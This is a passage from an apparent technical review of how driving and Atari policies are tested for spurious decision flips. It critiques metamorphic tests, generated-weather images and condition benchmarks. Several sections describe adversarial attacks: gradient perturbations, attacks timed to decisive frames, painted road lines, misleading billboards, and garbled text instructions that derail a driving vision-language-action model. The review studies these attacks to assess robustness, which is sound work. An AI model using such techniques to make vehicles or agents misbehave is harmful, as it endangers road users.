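| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Other single changes | 55 | 97 | 34 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Rambo in fog accounts for 65% of the 6,339 faults, so the total is weak evidence about steering networks in general. Rambo's design may explain both its weakness in fog and its robustness to brightness changes. Adding the same number to every pixel of three consecutive frames leaves the differences between them unchanged, unless pixel values reach the upper limit. Fog drawn separately on each frame would add differences unrelated to the car's motion.

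The counts for single changes also depend on a filter against false alarms, which the team added because of transformations such as large rotations. A 30° rotation moves a point 100 pixels above the pivot 50 pixels sideways, so a straight road appears to head to one side. Someone who took the picture at face value would steer that way, but someone who noticed the tilted horizon might conclude that the camera had tilted and keep straight on. The driver's original steering angle is therefore no longer a reliable label. A 3° rotation moves the same point only 5 pixels, and the label remains roughly right.

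The filter keeps a transformation at a given setting only if

|MSE(transformed images) − MSE(original images)| ≤ ε,

with ε = 0.03 for the counts above. The reasoning is that if a rotation changes the right angle, the old labels will fit badly on many images and the average error will jump. However, the average also jumps when a network can't cope with a harmless change. If a network steered wrongly on most images brightened by 100, the filter would discard that setting and all the errors with it. The 330 faults therefore leave out the changes that the networks handled worst.

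The team didn't apply the filter to fog, rain or combined changes. Epoch's MSE was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones, a gap of 0.08, so the filter would have removed all 135 of Epoch's fog faults. Fog may well be harder for these networks than extra brightness, but the two fault counts don't show by how much.

Images that violated the relation had an MSE of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. These correspond to typical deviations of 16° and 4.7° on the 25° scale. Part of the gap is inevitable, because an image counts as a violation only if its error is large. But the low error on the originals shows that the networks had mostly steered well on these scenes, so the alterations either disturbed the networks' steering or made the labels wrong.

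The researchers inspected the reported errors to estimate how often the labels were at fault, and agreed that 130 errors, about 2%, were false alarms. They describe this check as subjective and approximate, and they used no outside judges.

The faults from combined changes are especially suspect. The greedy search produced 1,339 images from 100 originals, and if those are the images behind the 820 faults, the networks failed on 61% of them. For single changes, the team generated 70,000 images and ran all three models on them. If the 330 faults come from those runs, the rate after filtering is below 0.2%. Combined changes may be that much harder for the networks, but an image may also no longer match its label after several rounds of shearing, shifting and enlarging.

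The researchers then added two-thirds of the foggy and rainy images to Epoch's training data and retrained it. On the remaining images, its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Because they split the images at random, many test frames were probably nearly identical to training frames with the same Photoshop effect. Epoch learned to handle that effect, but this doesn't establish that it would cope with real fog.

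### Human label or earlier output

The faults DeepTest reports are not the same as spurious flips, because its final check does not use the network's output on the original image. Suppose the driver went straight, and Chauffeur steered 13° left on the original and 13° right on a foggy copy. At λ = 5, DeepTest would report no fault, although the two outputs differ by 26°. If Chauffeur's output on the copy were instead 14° left, DeepTest would report a fault, although the two outputs differ by only 1°.

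Comparing a network's outputs before and after a change to its input measures the flip directly. Zhang and colleagues do this in DeepRoad, and the method also suits policies that produce paths or follow natural-language instructions. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) requires a robot's path to stay within a tolerance of its original path when the tester changes the lighting, adds objects far from the target or replaces "pick" with "grab" in the instruction.

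### Generated weather: DeepRoad

Zhang and colleagues built DeepRoad partly because they found DeepTest's weather unrealistic. Its fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke and didn't thicken with distance as real fog does. Its rain was lines drawn over a sharp image, without the blur that real rain causes when it wets the windscreen or lens. They argued that if a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

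DeepRoad generates bad-weather test images with UNIT, an image generator trained on real footage. The training data are sunny Udacity frames and 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain. The sunny and bad-weather frames don't have to show the same roads. UNIT learns to encode both kinds of image in one shared form, which should capture the content of the scene, and to decode that form as either sunny or bad weather. To make a snowy test image, it encodes a sunny frame and decodes it as snow. Training also penalises UNIT if converting an image to the other weather and back does not recover the original. This encourages UNIT to preserve the scene but does not guarantee that it will.

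In snow, at a tolerance of 10°, Chauffeur flipped on 4,839 frames, nearly seven times as many as in rain, while Rwightman flipped on 334, about half as many. Autumn again did worst, with 11,635 flips in snow at 10° and 10,239 even at 40°.

The researchers suggest that Autumn was fragile because its network has no memory of earlier frames. Its input may also explain the fragility. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image between frames, but DeepRoad generates each frame separately. If the snow texture changes from one frame to the next, the optical flow includes motion that never happened. Rambo, which broke down in DeepTest's fog, also compares neighbouring frames. Some of the largest counts in both studies may therefore reflect flicker in the test images rather than sensitivity to weather. Repeating the tests with weather that stays consistent over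 time would show whether they do.

Zhang and colleagues checked realism by printing generated images next to images of real snow and rain for readers to compare. They did not measure whether the road kept its shape in the generated images. They acknowledge that they lack a good standard for image quality and that cars or trees may go missing from generated images. If the generator erased a car, a flip on that frame would not be spurious.

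DeepRoad also includes a check that rejects camera images too unlike the training data. At one threshold, it rejected all the real rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The sunny images came from Udacity, like the training data, while the others came from YouTube. The check may have partly detected a different camera or place, so these rates don't show how well it recognises bad weather.

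### Metamorphic tests of Apollo

The Udacity models are small contest entries, but researchers have also applied metamorphic testing to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness of particular regions of a scene and found that this made the software detect obstacles inconsistently.

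An earlier test, from March 2018, concerned Apollo's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records them as points in space. Apollo uses a map to discard points outside the drivable area, so a few stray points beyond the road, such as reflections from an insect, should not hide an obstacle on it. The metamorphic relation was that every obstacle detected in the original recording must also appear after the testers add random points outside the drivable area. They ran 1,000 pairs of recordings for each number of added points:

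| Points added | Pairs in which Apollo reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

The testers easily kept the road unchanged by leaving every original point in place and adding new ones only outside the drivable area. For realism, they kept the new points' heights within the recording's existing range and chose their brightness similarly. Even 1,000 added points make up less than 1% of a typical recording, which has more than 100,000. Random scatter is still only a rough imitation of dust or sensor noise.

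The testers compared the number of obstacles, not their identities. This comparison can miss a fault, since a lost pedestrian and a new false obstacle cancel out. It can also exaggerate a fault, because the count falls when the software merges two neighbouring objects into one. They ran each recording once in each version, so a small part of the difference could be variation between runs, but that would not explain the steep rise with the number of points. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested training on altered data. The test left out the later stage that tracks obstacles over time, which might have kept an obstacle that was briefly lost, and it did not examine what the car would have done. The test shows that irrelevant input can disturb perception in a full driving system, which is one way a spurious flip could begin.

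### Test images from diffusion models

Recent tools mostly generate test images with diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt or another image. A tester can ask for snow or dusk without collecting footage of it. But the model can also widen a road or add a junction, so testers need to check that the road layout hasn't changed, more than they did with DeepTest.

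*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct safeguard. In its inpainting method, a simulator supplies a mask marking every road pixel, and the diffusion model repaints only what lies outside the mask, so the road, its markings and its position stay the same. Such a change is almost entirely irrelevant to a network whose only task is to keep its lane. The two other methods tested in the paper can alter the road because they change the whole image. One edits it according to an instruction, and the other refines it after inpainting to blend the old and new parts.

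To catch such changes, Baresi and colleagues use a second network to mark the road in the original and edited images, and they discard the edit if the two road shapes differ too much. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method, and inpainting did best. The check wrongly accepted as few as 3% of images. It compares only the road, so it would not detect a missing pedestrian. The researchers also leave out changes in grip on snow. To reduce flicker, they train a faster network to imitate the diffusion model consistently from frame to frame. This made simulator trials possible, and the trials exposed 20 times as many failures as the simulator's built-in conditions.

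Other teams rely on human judges. *DILLEMA* (2025) asked people whether roads, vehicles and pedestrians had been preserved in 100 edited driving images. Its figure of 99.7% valid images comes from a separate set of images for object classification, so it does not measure validity for road scenes. For *AutoMT*, users rated the realism of 118 test cases and found most of them realistic, but complained that some looked blurry and unnaturally smooth. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a toolkit that offers both DeepTest-style filters and generated changes, relies on its developers to inspect each type of change. This takes less work than inspecting every image, but it can miss a change that is harmless on most roads and hides the lane on a few.

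Automated judges can check more images. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) uses measures of image similarity and a vision-language model that flags distorted geometry or inconsistent lighting in its local edits. This helps catch obvious defects, but the model may miss a small shift in a lane marking that matters for steering. *CLAP* (2026) uses an image editor to make rainy and dusk versions of recorded scenes, and keeps the original driving path as the label. It instructs the editor to preserve the road geometry and lane markings, but the editor may not comply. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) lists visually implausible content among the failures of its editing method.

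Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether flips on generated images reveal faults that matter, using recordings of a DAVE-2 network that crashed in Udacity's simulator. They edited frames with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL and treated a large change in the network's output as a warning of a crash. Their three edits altered the background, added snow or narrowed the lane. The last edit may be relevant to the driving decision, since a driver may slow down in a narrower lane. To limit damage to the scene, they used a low edit strength of 0.2 and prompted the model to avoid distorted or unrealistic images, but they don't report measuring whether the road kept its shape.

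The snow edit gave a warning in 141 of 196 crash cases and in 72 of 480 normal ones, so a network whose decision flips on edited images seems more likely to be close to a crash. The comparison with DeepRoad is less convincing. The paper reports that 66% of the warnings from the snow edit were correct, against 15% for DeepRoad, but it tested DeepRoad on 3,901 normal cases instead of 480. With 3,901 normal cases and the same rate of false alarms, the snow edit would have produced about 585 false warnings, and only 19% of its warnings would have been correct.

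## Adversarial attacks on policies

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input that is computed to make the output wrong. Researchers first studied them in image classifiers, and since 2017 have also used them against policies that play video games or steer cars. A perturbation too small for a person to notice does not change the correct action, so if the policy's action changes in response, the flip is spurious. Many policies flip easily under attack, but this is weak evidence of how often they flip when nobody is attacking them.

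### From classifiers to policies

A classifier's loss, J, is a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Training lowers the loss, whereas an attacker changes the image x to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for classifiers, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x).

Here ε is the size of the change to each pixel, not the tolerance for a flip. Like DeepXplore, FGSM computes a gradient for every pixel, but it uses only the gradient's sign. It raises or lowers each pixel by ε, whichever increases the loss.

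A policy's input has no correct label. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore treated the action that the policy prefers on the unaltered image, a*, as the correct one. If π(a|x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, the loss is

J = −ln π(a*|x).

This works only if the policy already performs well, since otherwise the attack might push it away from a mistake. For a network that outputs a steering angle, an attacker can instead use the squared difference between the network's angle and the driver's.

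A hypothetical policy sees two pixels, with values between 0 and 1. It steers right when z = 10x₁ − 8x₂ is positive and left when z is negative, and it gives "right" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On the image (0.50, 0.60), z is 0.2, the probability of "right" is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. The gradient of the loss is (−4.5, 3.6), so FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With ε = 0.02, the new image is (0.48, 0.62), z falls to −0.16 and the policy steers left. Darkening both pixels by 0.02 would only lower z to 0.16, so the policy would still steer right. Uniform darkening must exceed 0.1 to flip the decision, about nine times the change FGSM needs, because the effects of the two pixels largely cancel out.

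FGSM's advantage over random changes grows with the number of pixels. If z depends on d pixels with weights of equal size, FGSM makes every pixel change push z in the same direction. The effects of equally small random changes mostly cancel, so their combined effect is typically smaller by a factor of √d. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take in 28,224 pixel values, so the factor is 168. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over surprisingly large ranges of input, which is why one step of FGSM can work.

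### Attacks on Atari players

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from a reward, here the game score. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future score each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate, while A3C and TRPO train a network that outputs a probability for each action. Each policy's input was the last four frames, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers attacked up to three of the best policies for each game and algorithm and averaged the scores over ten games.

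In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255, too small for a person to see. Ordinary digital images store only whole grey levels, so rounding would erase the change, and an attacker would have to insert it inside the policy's software. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

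The team also tested a version of the attack that changed a few pixels by large amounts while keeping the total change the same. With ε = 0.001, that total could turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. This version lowered the scores most. In one Pong example, it added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. That flip is hardly spurious, since a Pong player should respond to the position of the ball.

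An attacker can succeed without access to the target policy. Perturbations computed on one policy also lowered the scores of others trained for the same game. The effect was smaller than with full access, and smaller still when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. Policies trained for the same task therefore share some weaknesses, which differential testing could miss.

### Attacks at chosen moments

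Huang and colleagues altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, altered only the frames on which the policy had a strong preference. They measured the strength of preference in situation s as

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions. In Pong, a policy might give "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02 when the ball is about to pass the paddle, so c is 0.88. When the ball is far away, the probabilities may be nearly equal and c is close to zero. The attack runs only when c exceeds a threshold, and it pushes the policy towards its least preferred action.

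Across five games, attacking a quarter of the frames lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The timing of a flip therefore matters as much as the number of flips. Counts of flipped frames, such as DeepRoad's, weigh a wrong steering angle on an empty straight road the same as one at the start of a bend.

Lin and colleagues also steered policies towards situations chosen by the attacker. They planned a sequence of actions using a network that predicts future frames, then altered each frame so that the policy would take the next planned action. In three of the five games, the policy reached the target situation within 40 steps in more than 70% of attempts. The method worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

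This attack is possible because a policy's actions, unlike a classifier's labels, affect its next inputs, so errors can accumulate. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second on a straight road, and a perturbation makes it follow a curve with a radius of 500 metres. If the perturbation lasts for one frame at 30 frames a second, the car's heading changes by 0.001 radians, and after three seconds the car is less than 5 centimetres from its original path. If the perturbation lasts for the full three seconds, the car is 2 metres from that path and probably in another lane. This assumes that the policy neither corrects the drift nor adds to it.

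### Altered camera images

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, presented at the SafeThings workshop in 2019, reports attacks on steering networks by an attacker who can alter the camera image inside the car's electronics. In one experiment, the networks classified the direction as left, straight or right, and the researchers tried to get each of 300 images classified as each of the two wrong directions. Every attempt on the Epoch model succeeded once the perturbation could reach a size of 0.82 (the square root of the summed squared changes). Spread evenly over the 49,152 values in each image, that is about one grey level per value. The altered images looked similar to the originals but slightly darker.

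For a network based on Nvidia's design, the figure was 121, and the paper concludes that this network is more robust. But the paper also states that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the largest possible perturbation is 222, and one of 121 would wreck the image, yet the published examples still look like the original roads. The figure may refer to a scale of 0 to 255, where it would be about half a grey level per value. In that case, the Nvidia-style network would be the more fragile of the two.

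In a second experiment, the Epoch model output an angle, and the attack raised its squared error on 100 images by a factor of up to 69, mainly because the original errors were tiny. The largest squared error after the attack was 0.014, equivalent to an error of 3.0° on the study's scale, compared with at most 1.1° before. The attack could therefore have changed an output by at most 4.1°, even by moving it from one side of the driver's angle to the other, which is not a flip at a tolerance of 5°. In the published example, the steering goes from 4.25° left to 2.25° left, but the caption gives an error equivalent to 5.6° for that image, which conflicts with the stated maximum. The researchers chose settings that kept the perturbations small, so a stronger attack might do more harm.

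### Painted lines and roadside images

An attacker who cannot reach the car's electronics could try to alter the scene instead. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, added black lines to roads in CARLA, a driving simulator. The lines resembled skid marks, which few human drivers would find confusing. The main target was a policy trained by imitation. The effect of a line depends on the whole drive, so the researchers couldn't simply follow a gradient to find effective lines. Instead, they ran the simulator with different lines and used the results to choose which to try next.

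The results depended strongly on the quantity the search was designed to maximise. The table gives the share of 600 guided runs that ended in a collision.

| Quantity maximised | Left bend | Straight road | Right bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 0% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Total change in steering | 0% | 7.5% | 95.2% |

A better search raised the collision rate on the right bend tenfold, although the policy was the same. These percentages therefore measure how well the search found harmful lines, not how often the car would crash on roads with skid marks. On the left bend, no line caused a collision, but with the most effective search the car entered the opposite lane in 99.8% of runs.

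Boloor and colleagues also looked for the cause. On one frame of the right bend, the network steered right with a value of 0.58, and the strongest activity in one of its layers traced back to the double yellow line. With black lines on the road, it steered left with a value of 0.18, and the activity traced back to the black lines. On an ordinary left bend, it steered left with a value of 0.24, and the strongest activity traced back to the kerb. They suspect that the network mistook the black lines for a kerb. This explanation fits all three images, but they examined only one frame of each kind. A stronger test would vary how much the lines look like a kerb and check whether the steering changes accordingly.

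*DeepBillboard* (2018) describes a test with a real printed billboard beside a straight campus road. The team computed images meant to mislead a steering network across many frames as a car approaches. A person drove past at 20 miles per hour, and the network processed the recorded video afterwards, so the test was open-loop. With a plain white billboard, the network steered almost straight. With the computed images, its steering was off by more than 19.8° on 268 of 900 frames.

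The effect varied with the light. At dusk, the image designed to push the steering left exceeded the threshold on every frame, while the one designed to push it right never did. Under cloud, the left-pushing image never exceeded it, and the right-pushing one did on 26% of frames. In sunshine, the average error for the left-pushing image was 8.9°, compared with a predicted 23.3°. Printing and changing light evidently weakened the attack.

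The team chose 19.8° because they calculated that a car at that speed would move a metre sideways in a third of a second. They treated the steering angle as the car's direction of travel. If the car's axles were 2.7 metres apart and its front wheels were turned by 19.8°, it would move about 0.6 metres sideways in that time. If the angle refers to the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels, the car would move a few centimetres. In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) also designed misleading roadside images, because many earlier attacks altered the whole scene, including the sky, and nobody could reproduce them outdoors.

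### Recent end-to-end and vision-language-action policies

Newer policies remain vulnerable. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks on the camera images of end-to-end policies as they drove in CARLA. Altering only some of the frames significantly degraded the driving, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found in Atari games. The paper also proposes a network that detects attacks, but the attackers in the test did not know about it.

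VLAs can take written instructions, which gives an attacker another input to alter. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested this on two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving VLA, which plans a path and writes out its reasoning. They left the camera images unchanged but changed capital letters, scrambled words and added wrong characters in the text, as faulty speech recognition might. These changes didn't alter the meaning, so a sound policy should drive the same way.

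In the open-loop tests, the researchers tried several garbled versions of each instruction and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. For one version of Alpamayo, between 76% and 89% of attacks changed the targeted part of the written reasoning. Repeated tries can make a modest weakness look severe. If each garbled version had a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time.

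The closed-loop part involved no such selection. The policy received one randomly garbled text at each step of a simulated drive, and in up to 72% of cases the car's position was wrong by more than a set margin over a stretch of the drive. This figure is closer to a measure of ordinary fragility, at least for a car whose text input is constantly garbled. Because simulated drives vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the error in an ungarbled run of the same scene. This does not remove chance entirely, since two ungarbled runs may also differ in how far they drift. The right baseline for the 72% would be the rate at which two ungarbled runs differ by the same margin. Simple filtering of the text substantially reduced the problem.

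### Brightness and contrast compared with computed perturbations

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compares computed perturbations with ordinary image changes on Atari policies. The computed perturbations came from the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action and is usually stronger than FGSM. The ordinary changes included blur, small rotations, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. The brightness and contrast changes replaced each pixel value s with αs + β, using the same α and β for the whole image.

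In the table, a loss of 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum. The perceptual distance uses the activity of an image-recognition network to estimate how different the altered image looks to a person.

| Game | Score loss: computed / brightness and contrast | Perceptual distance: computed / brightness and contrast | α, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 1.2, 40 |
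| JamesBond | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.9, 20 |
| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 1.7, 40 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 2.4, −275 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 2.4, −260 |

Changes in brightness and contrast harmed the policies about as much as the computed perturbations in four games and much more in JamesBond, and they altered the frames by a smaller perceptual distance in every game. They required neither the policy's weights nor a new calculation for each frame. This matters for driving because light changes on every road, while a pattern computed for a particular network does not occur naturally.

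Some of these changes are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the software clips values to that range, the Riverraid setting turns every pixel below 115 black, and the Pong setting turns every pixel above 126 white. Such changes could hide objects that a player needs to see, whatever the perceptual distance. The JamesBond setting is milder, since it changes a value of 100 to 110, but the policy still lost 91% of its achievable score. Korkmaz also used different settings for each game, so the losses don't show what a randomly chosen lighting change would do.

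A driving VLA coped much better with a large change in brightness. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes with the brightness reduced to 40%. The average distance between the planned path and the driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.06 metres, which could be due to chance. Yet the plan deviated from the original by more than 5 metres in 51.7% of scenes. The 5-metre threshold applies to the combined deviation at all 64 points of the path, and corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. Some of the shifts must have brought the plan closer to the driver's path, or the average error would have grown more. Weak random noise, which left accuracy unchanged, also pushed the deviation above this threshold in 18.8% of scenes, so darkness may not explain all the changes.

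### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to a policy's training, or penalises the policy if a small perturbation could change its choice. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) retrained Pong policies on inputs with either random noise or FGSM perturbations added. In preliminary results, both methods made the policies more resistant to FGSM, and training on FGSM perturbations may have worked better.

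A driving policy that resists FGSM may still fail when the light changes. Adversarial training usually covers all perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε, so it should protect against a uniform brightening smaller than ε. But ε is often tiny. Even the 0.007 that Lin and colleagues used is less than two grey levels, and a passing cloud can change an image by far more.

Korkmaz tested two advanced methods of adversarial training, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, against ordinary image changes. In one comparison, adversarial training, which is meant to make policies robust, made a policy more fragile. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected an ordinarily trained one. Those changes are slight if the scale is 0 to 255.

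The other results are less clear. With the stronger settings from the earlier comparison, nearly all the policies collapsed regardless of training. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN protected almost completely against blur, with a score loss of 0.003 compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. Korkmaz's explanation fits both findings. Computed perturbations consist mostly of fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, and training against them makes a policy less sensitive to such detail. Blur removes fine detail, so the training can help, whereas brightness changes the whole image evenly.

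*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) likewise reports that adversarially trained policies remain vulnerable to attack and generalise worse than ordinarily trained ones, but it relies on Korkmaz's own earlier papers for this. Independent tests on driving policies would be stronger evidence than tests on more Atari games. For now, there is better evidence in driving for training on the expected change itself, which fixed the problem Nvidia's car had with sunshine.

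### Worst cases and ordinary driving

The main objection to adversarial tests is that they find worst-case inputs that a car may never encounter. Priyadershi and Frtunikj left such attacks out of their study partly for this reason. They argue that fog and glare occur in routine driving, while attacks that use gradients remain largely confined to academic work. The linear example with 28,224 pixels supports their argument. A random pattern's effect would have to be 17 standard deviations from its average to reach even a tenth of the computed pattern's effect, which in practice never happens. A policy can therefore be very easy to attack even if camera noise almost never flips its decisions.

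The objection is weaker where someone might attack on purpose, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. It also doesn't apply to a second use of these tests, finding out what a policy depends on. For example, the painted lines suggest that the policy confuses dark lines with kerbs, so a tester can look for ordinary skid marks or tar seams that might cause the same confusion.

Tests with roadside images provide similar but weaker evidence. Nvidia's engineers found that shifting the background usually had little effect on steering, yet an adversarial billboard changed the steering of similar networks by many degrees. These findings are compatible because a network may ignore most backgrounds and still respond strongly to a few. In digital tests, *DeepBillboard* found the smallest errors in a network whose training images had been cropped to the road surface, but that network also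 had other protections, so cropping may not fully explain the result. Because the white billboard had almost no effect, the tests don't show that ordinary advertisements would mislead any of these networks.

Perturbations spread thinly over the whole image are the hardest to interpret because they don't identify a feature that a tester could look for on a real road. They do show that the policy is sensitive to something other than lanes and kerbs, perhaps patterns that helped predict the driver's steering in training but are easy to disturb.

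A worst-case search is most informative about normal driving when the tester limits it to changes that normally occur. For brightness, the tester can sweep through a range of shifts to find the smallest one that flips the policy's decision on each frame, then compare it with the shifts that cameras record on real drives. Passing clouds will often cause flips if the smallest shift is 5 grey levels, but rarely if it is 100.

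## Benchmarks that vary one condition at a time

Benchmarks of driving conditions measure how much worse a policy drives after an ordinary change, such as nightfall or rain, whereas searches and attacks are used to find inputs on which it fails. If the rainy test also uses a harder road, a lower score cannot be attributed to the rain alone. A factorial design avoids this by holding the route fixed and changing the conditions singly and in combination.

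Let s₀ be the score under the original conditions, s₁ and s₂ the scores after two different single changes, and s₁₂ the score after both together. If the two losses simply add up,

s₁₂ = s₁ + s₂ − s₀.

Suppose a policy scores 100% on a dry day, 70% on a dry night and 90% on a rainy day. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 60% on a rainy night. If the policy scores only 40%, darkness and rain interact, and rain lowers the score more at night than by day.

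*WZPlanner* (2026), a study of path planning around roadworks, runs the same 76 simulated scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night, then compares scores route by route. But light and weather change together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Five factors and up to three changes

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tried to separate such effects. They describe an environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained most of their policies in one environment, rural roads with cars on dry summer days, and tested them in environments that differed from it in one, two or three factors. They ran the tests in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into views that shift as the simulated car moves.

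Some of the policies, including a convolutional network and a small vision transformer (ViT), learned from driving images alone. A ViT divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Other policies put a small ViT on top of a foundation model, a large network trained on general images and sometimes text. The foundation model was frozen, so its weights did not change during driving training.

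| Policy | No change | One change | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Small ViT | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Small ViT, 16 frames at a time | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT with features from BLIP-2 | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Policies with features from two other foundation models, CLIP and DINO, stayed between 82% and 89%. Averaged over policies, performance fell by 31.2% from rural to urban roads, 31.0% from day to night, 10.3% when animals replaced cars, and 6.9% in moderate rain. It fell by 9.6% from summer to autumn, but by 84.6% from autumn to spring. The paper describes only one autumn-trained policy, which learned from a single recorded drive, so the 84.6% drop may be due more to scarce data than to the change of season.

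The paper's accuracy scores are based on whole runs, not on the share of steering commands that were correct. Each run lasts up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 steps a second, and ends early if the car fails, for instance by leaving its lane or hitting something. The appendix defines route completion as the share of the 200 steps driven before a failure, and success as finishing all 200. If one run finishes and another fails at step 100, completion averages 75% while the success rate is 50%. The paper doesn't make clear which measure it reports as accuracy, but scores such as 60.6% suggest completion, because each condition had 100 runs and a success rate would normally be a whole percentage. If so, the small ViT's 63% with one change means it drove for an average of 4.2 seconds out of 6.7.

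The policies that score 100% before any change have comparable baselines, but those that process several frames do not. Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame policies as more resilient to a first change because the 16-frame ViT lost only half a point. But that model was already failing on familiar roads, and after one change it still scored slightly lower than the single-frame ViT.

### Different conditions, different roads

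With BLIP-2 features, the score rose from 87.6% with two changes to 89.8% with three. Mallak and Maalouf take such rises as evidence that some changes offset each other. A simpler explanation is that each average covers different environments. The average for one change, 89.0%, covers five environments. The policy scored between 92% and 98% in four of them, but 60.6% on urban roads on dry summer days. The average for three changes covers rural snow, urban night and urban rain, all with animals, and leaves out dry urban roads by day.

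The same policy scored 92.1% on rural roads at night. If the losses from darkness and from the urban scene simply added up, it would have scored 52.7% on urban roads at night, but it scored 84.8%. The researchers suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again. Street lighting can't explain why the policy also scored 80.7% in urban rain, 20 points higher than on dry urban roads in daytime. VISTA replays recorded drives, so the dry daytime recordings probably showed harder stretches of road. If so, the study changed the route along with the labeled condition, and part of the 31% loss on urban roads comes from the particular roads recorded.

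The finding that rain does little harm has even less evidence behind it. In the published results for individual environments, rain appears only on urban roads, so for a policy trained only on rural roads, the scene changes along with the weather. The only result that isolates rain is for a BLIP-2 policy that had also trained on urban roads by day. It scored 93.1%, and the shortfall from 100% matches the reported average loss of 6.86%. The small networks may perform much worse in rain.

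A similar problem affects the claim that training in winter snow protects best against single changes. With one change, the winter-trained policy scored 98% and a summer-trained one scored 65%. But only one of the listed environments differs from the winter policy's training conditions by a single factor, with animals replacing cars.

The loss at night is more convincing because the BLIP-2 policy lost only 8 points on rural roads at night, so those roads were not especially hard to drive. The much larger losses of other policies must come mostly from how they process dark images.

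### Restyled scenes

An image generator can change how a scene looks while keeping the road the same. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the generator Flux to restyle 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM in ten ways, including rain, snow, sunset, dust, digital noise and the look of an old photograph. Each scene has three camera views, so their benchmark, navdream, contains 69,120 restyled images.

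The three planners tested work in different ways. LTF calculates a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy candidate paths, and GTRS-Dense picks the best path from a large set. The score penalizes collisions, leaving the road and breaking traffic rules, and also includes measures such as progress and comfort. The table shows each planner's score on the original images, then on the restyled ones. The final tests used five styles, and the planners in the middle column were trained on the other five.

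| Planner | Standard training | Other styles added | Frozen DINOv3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

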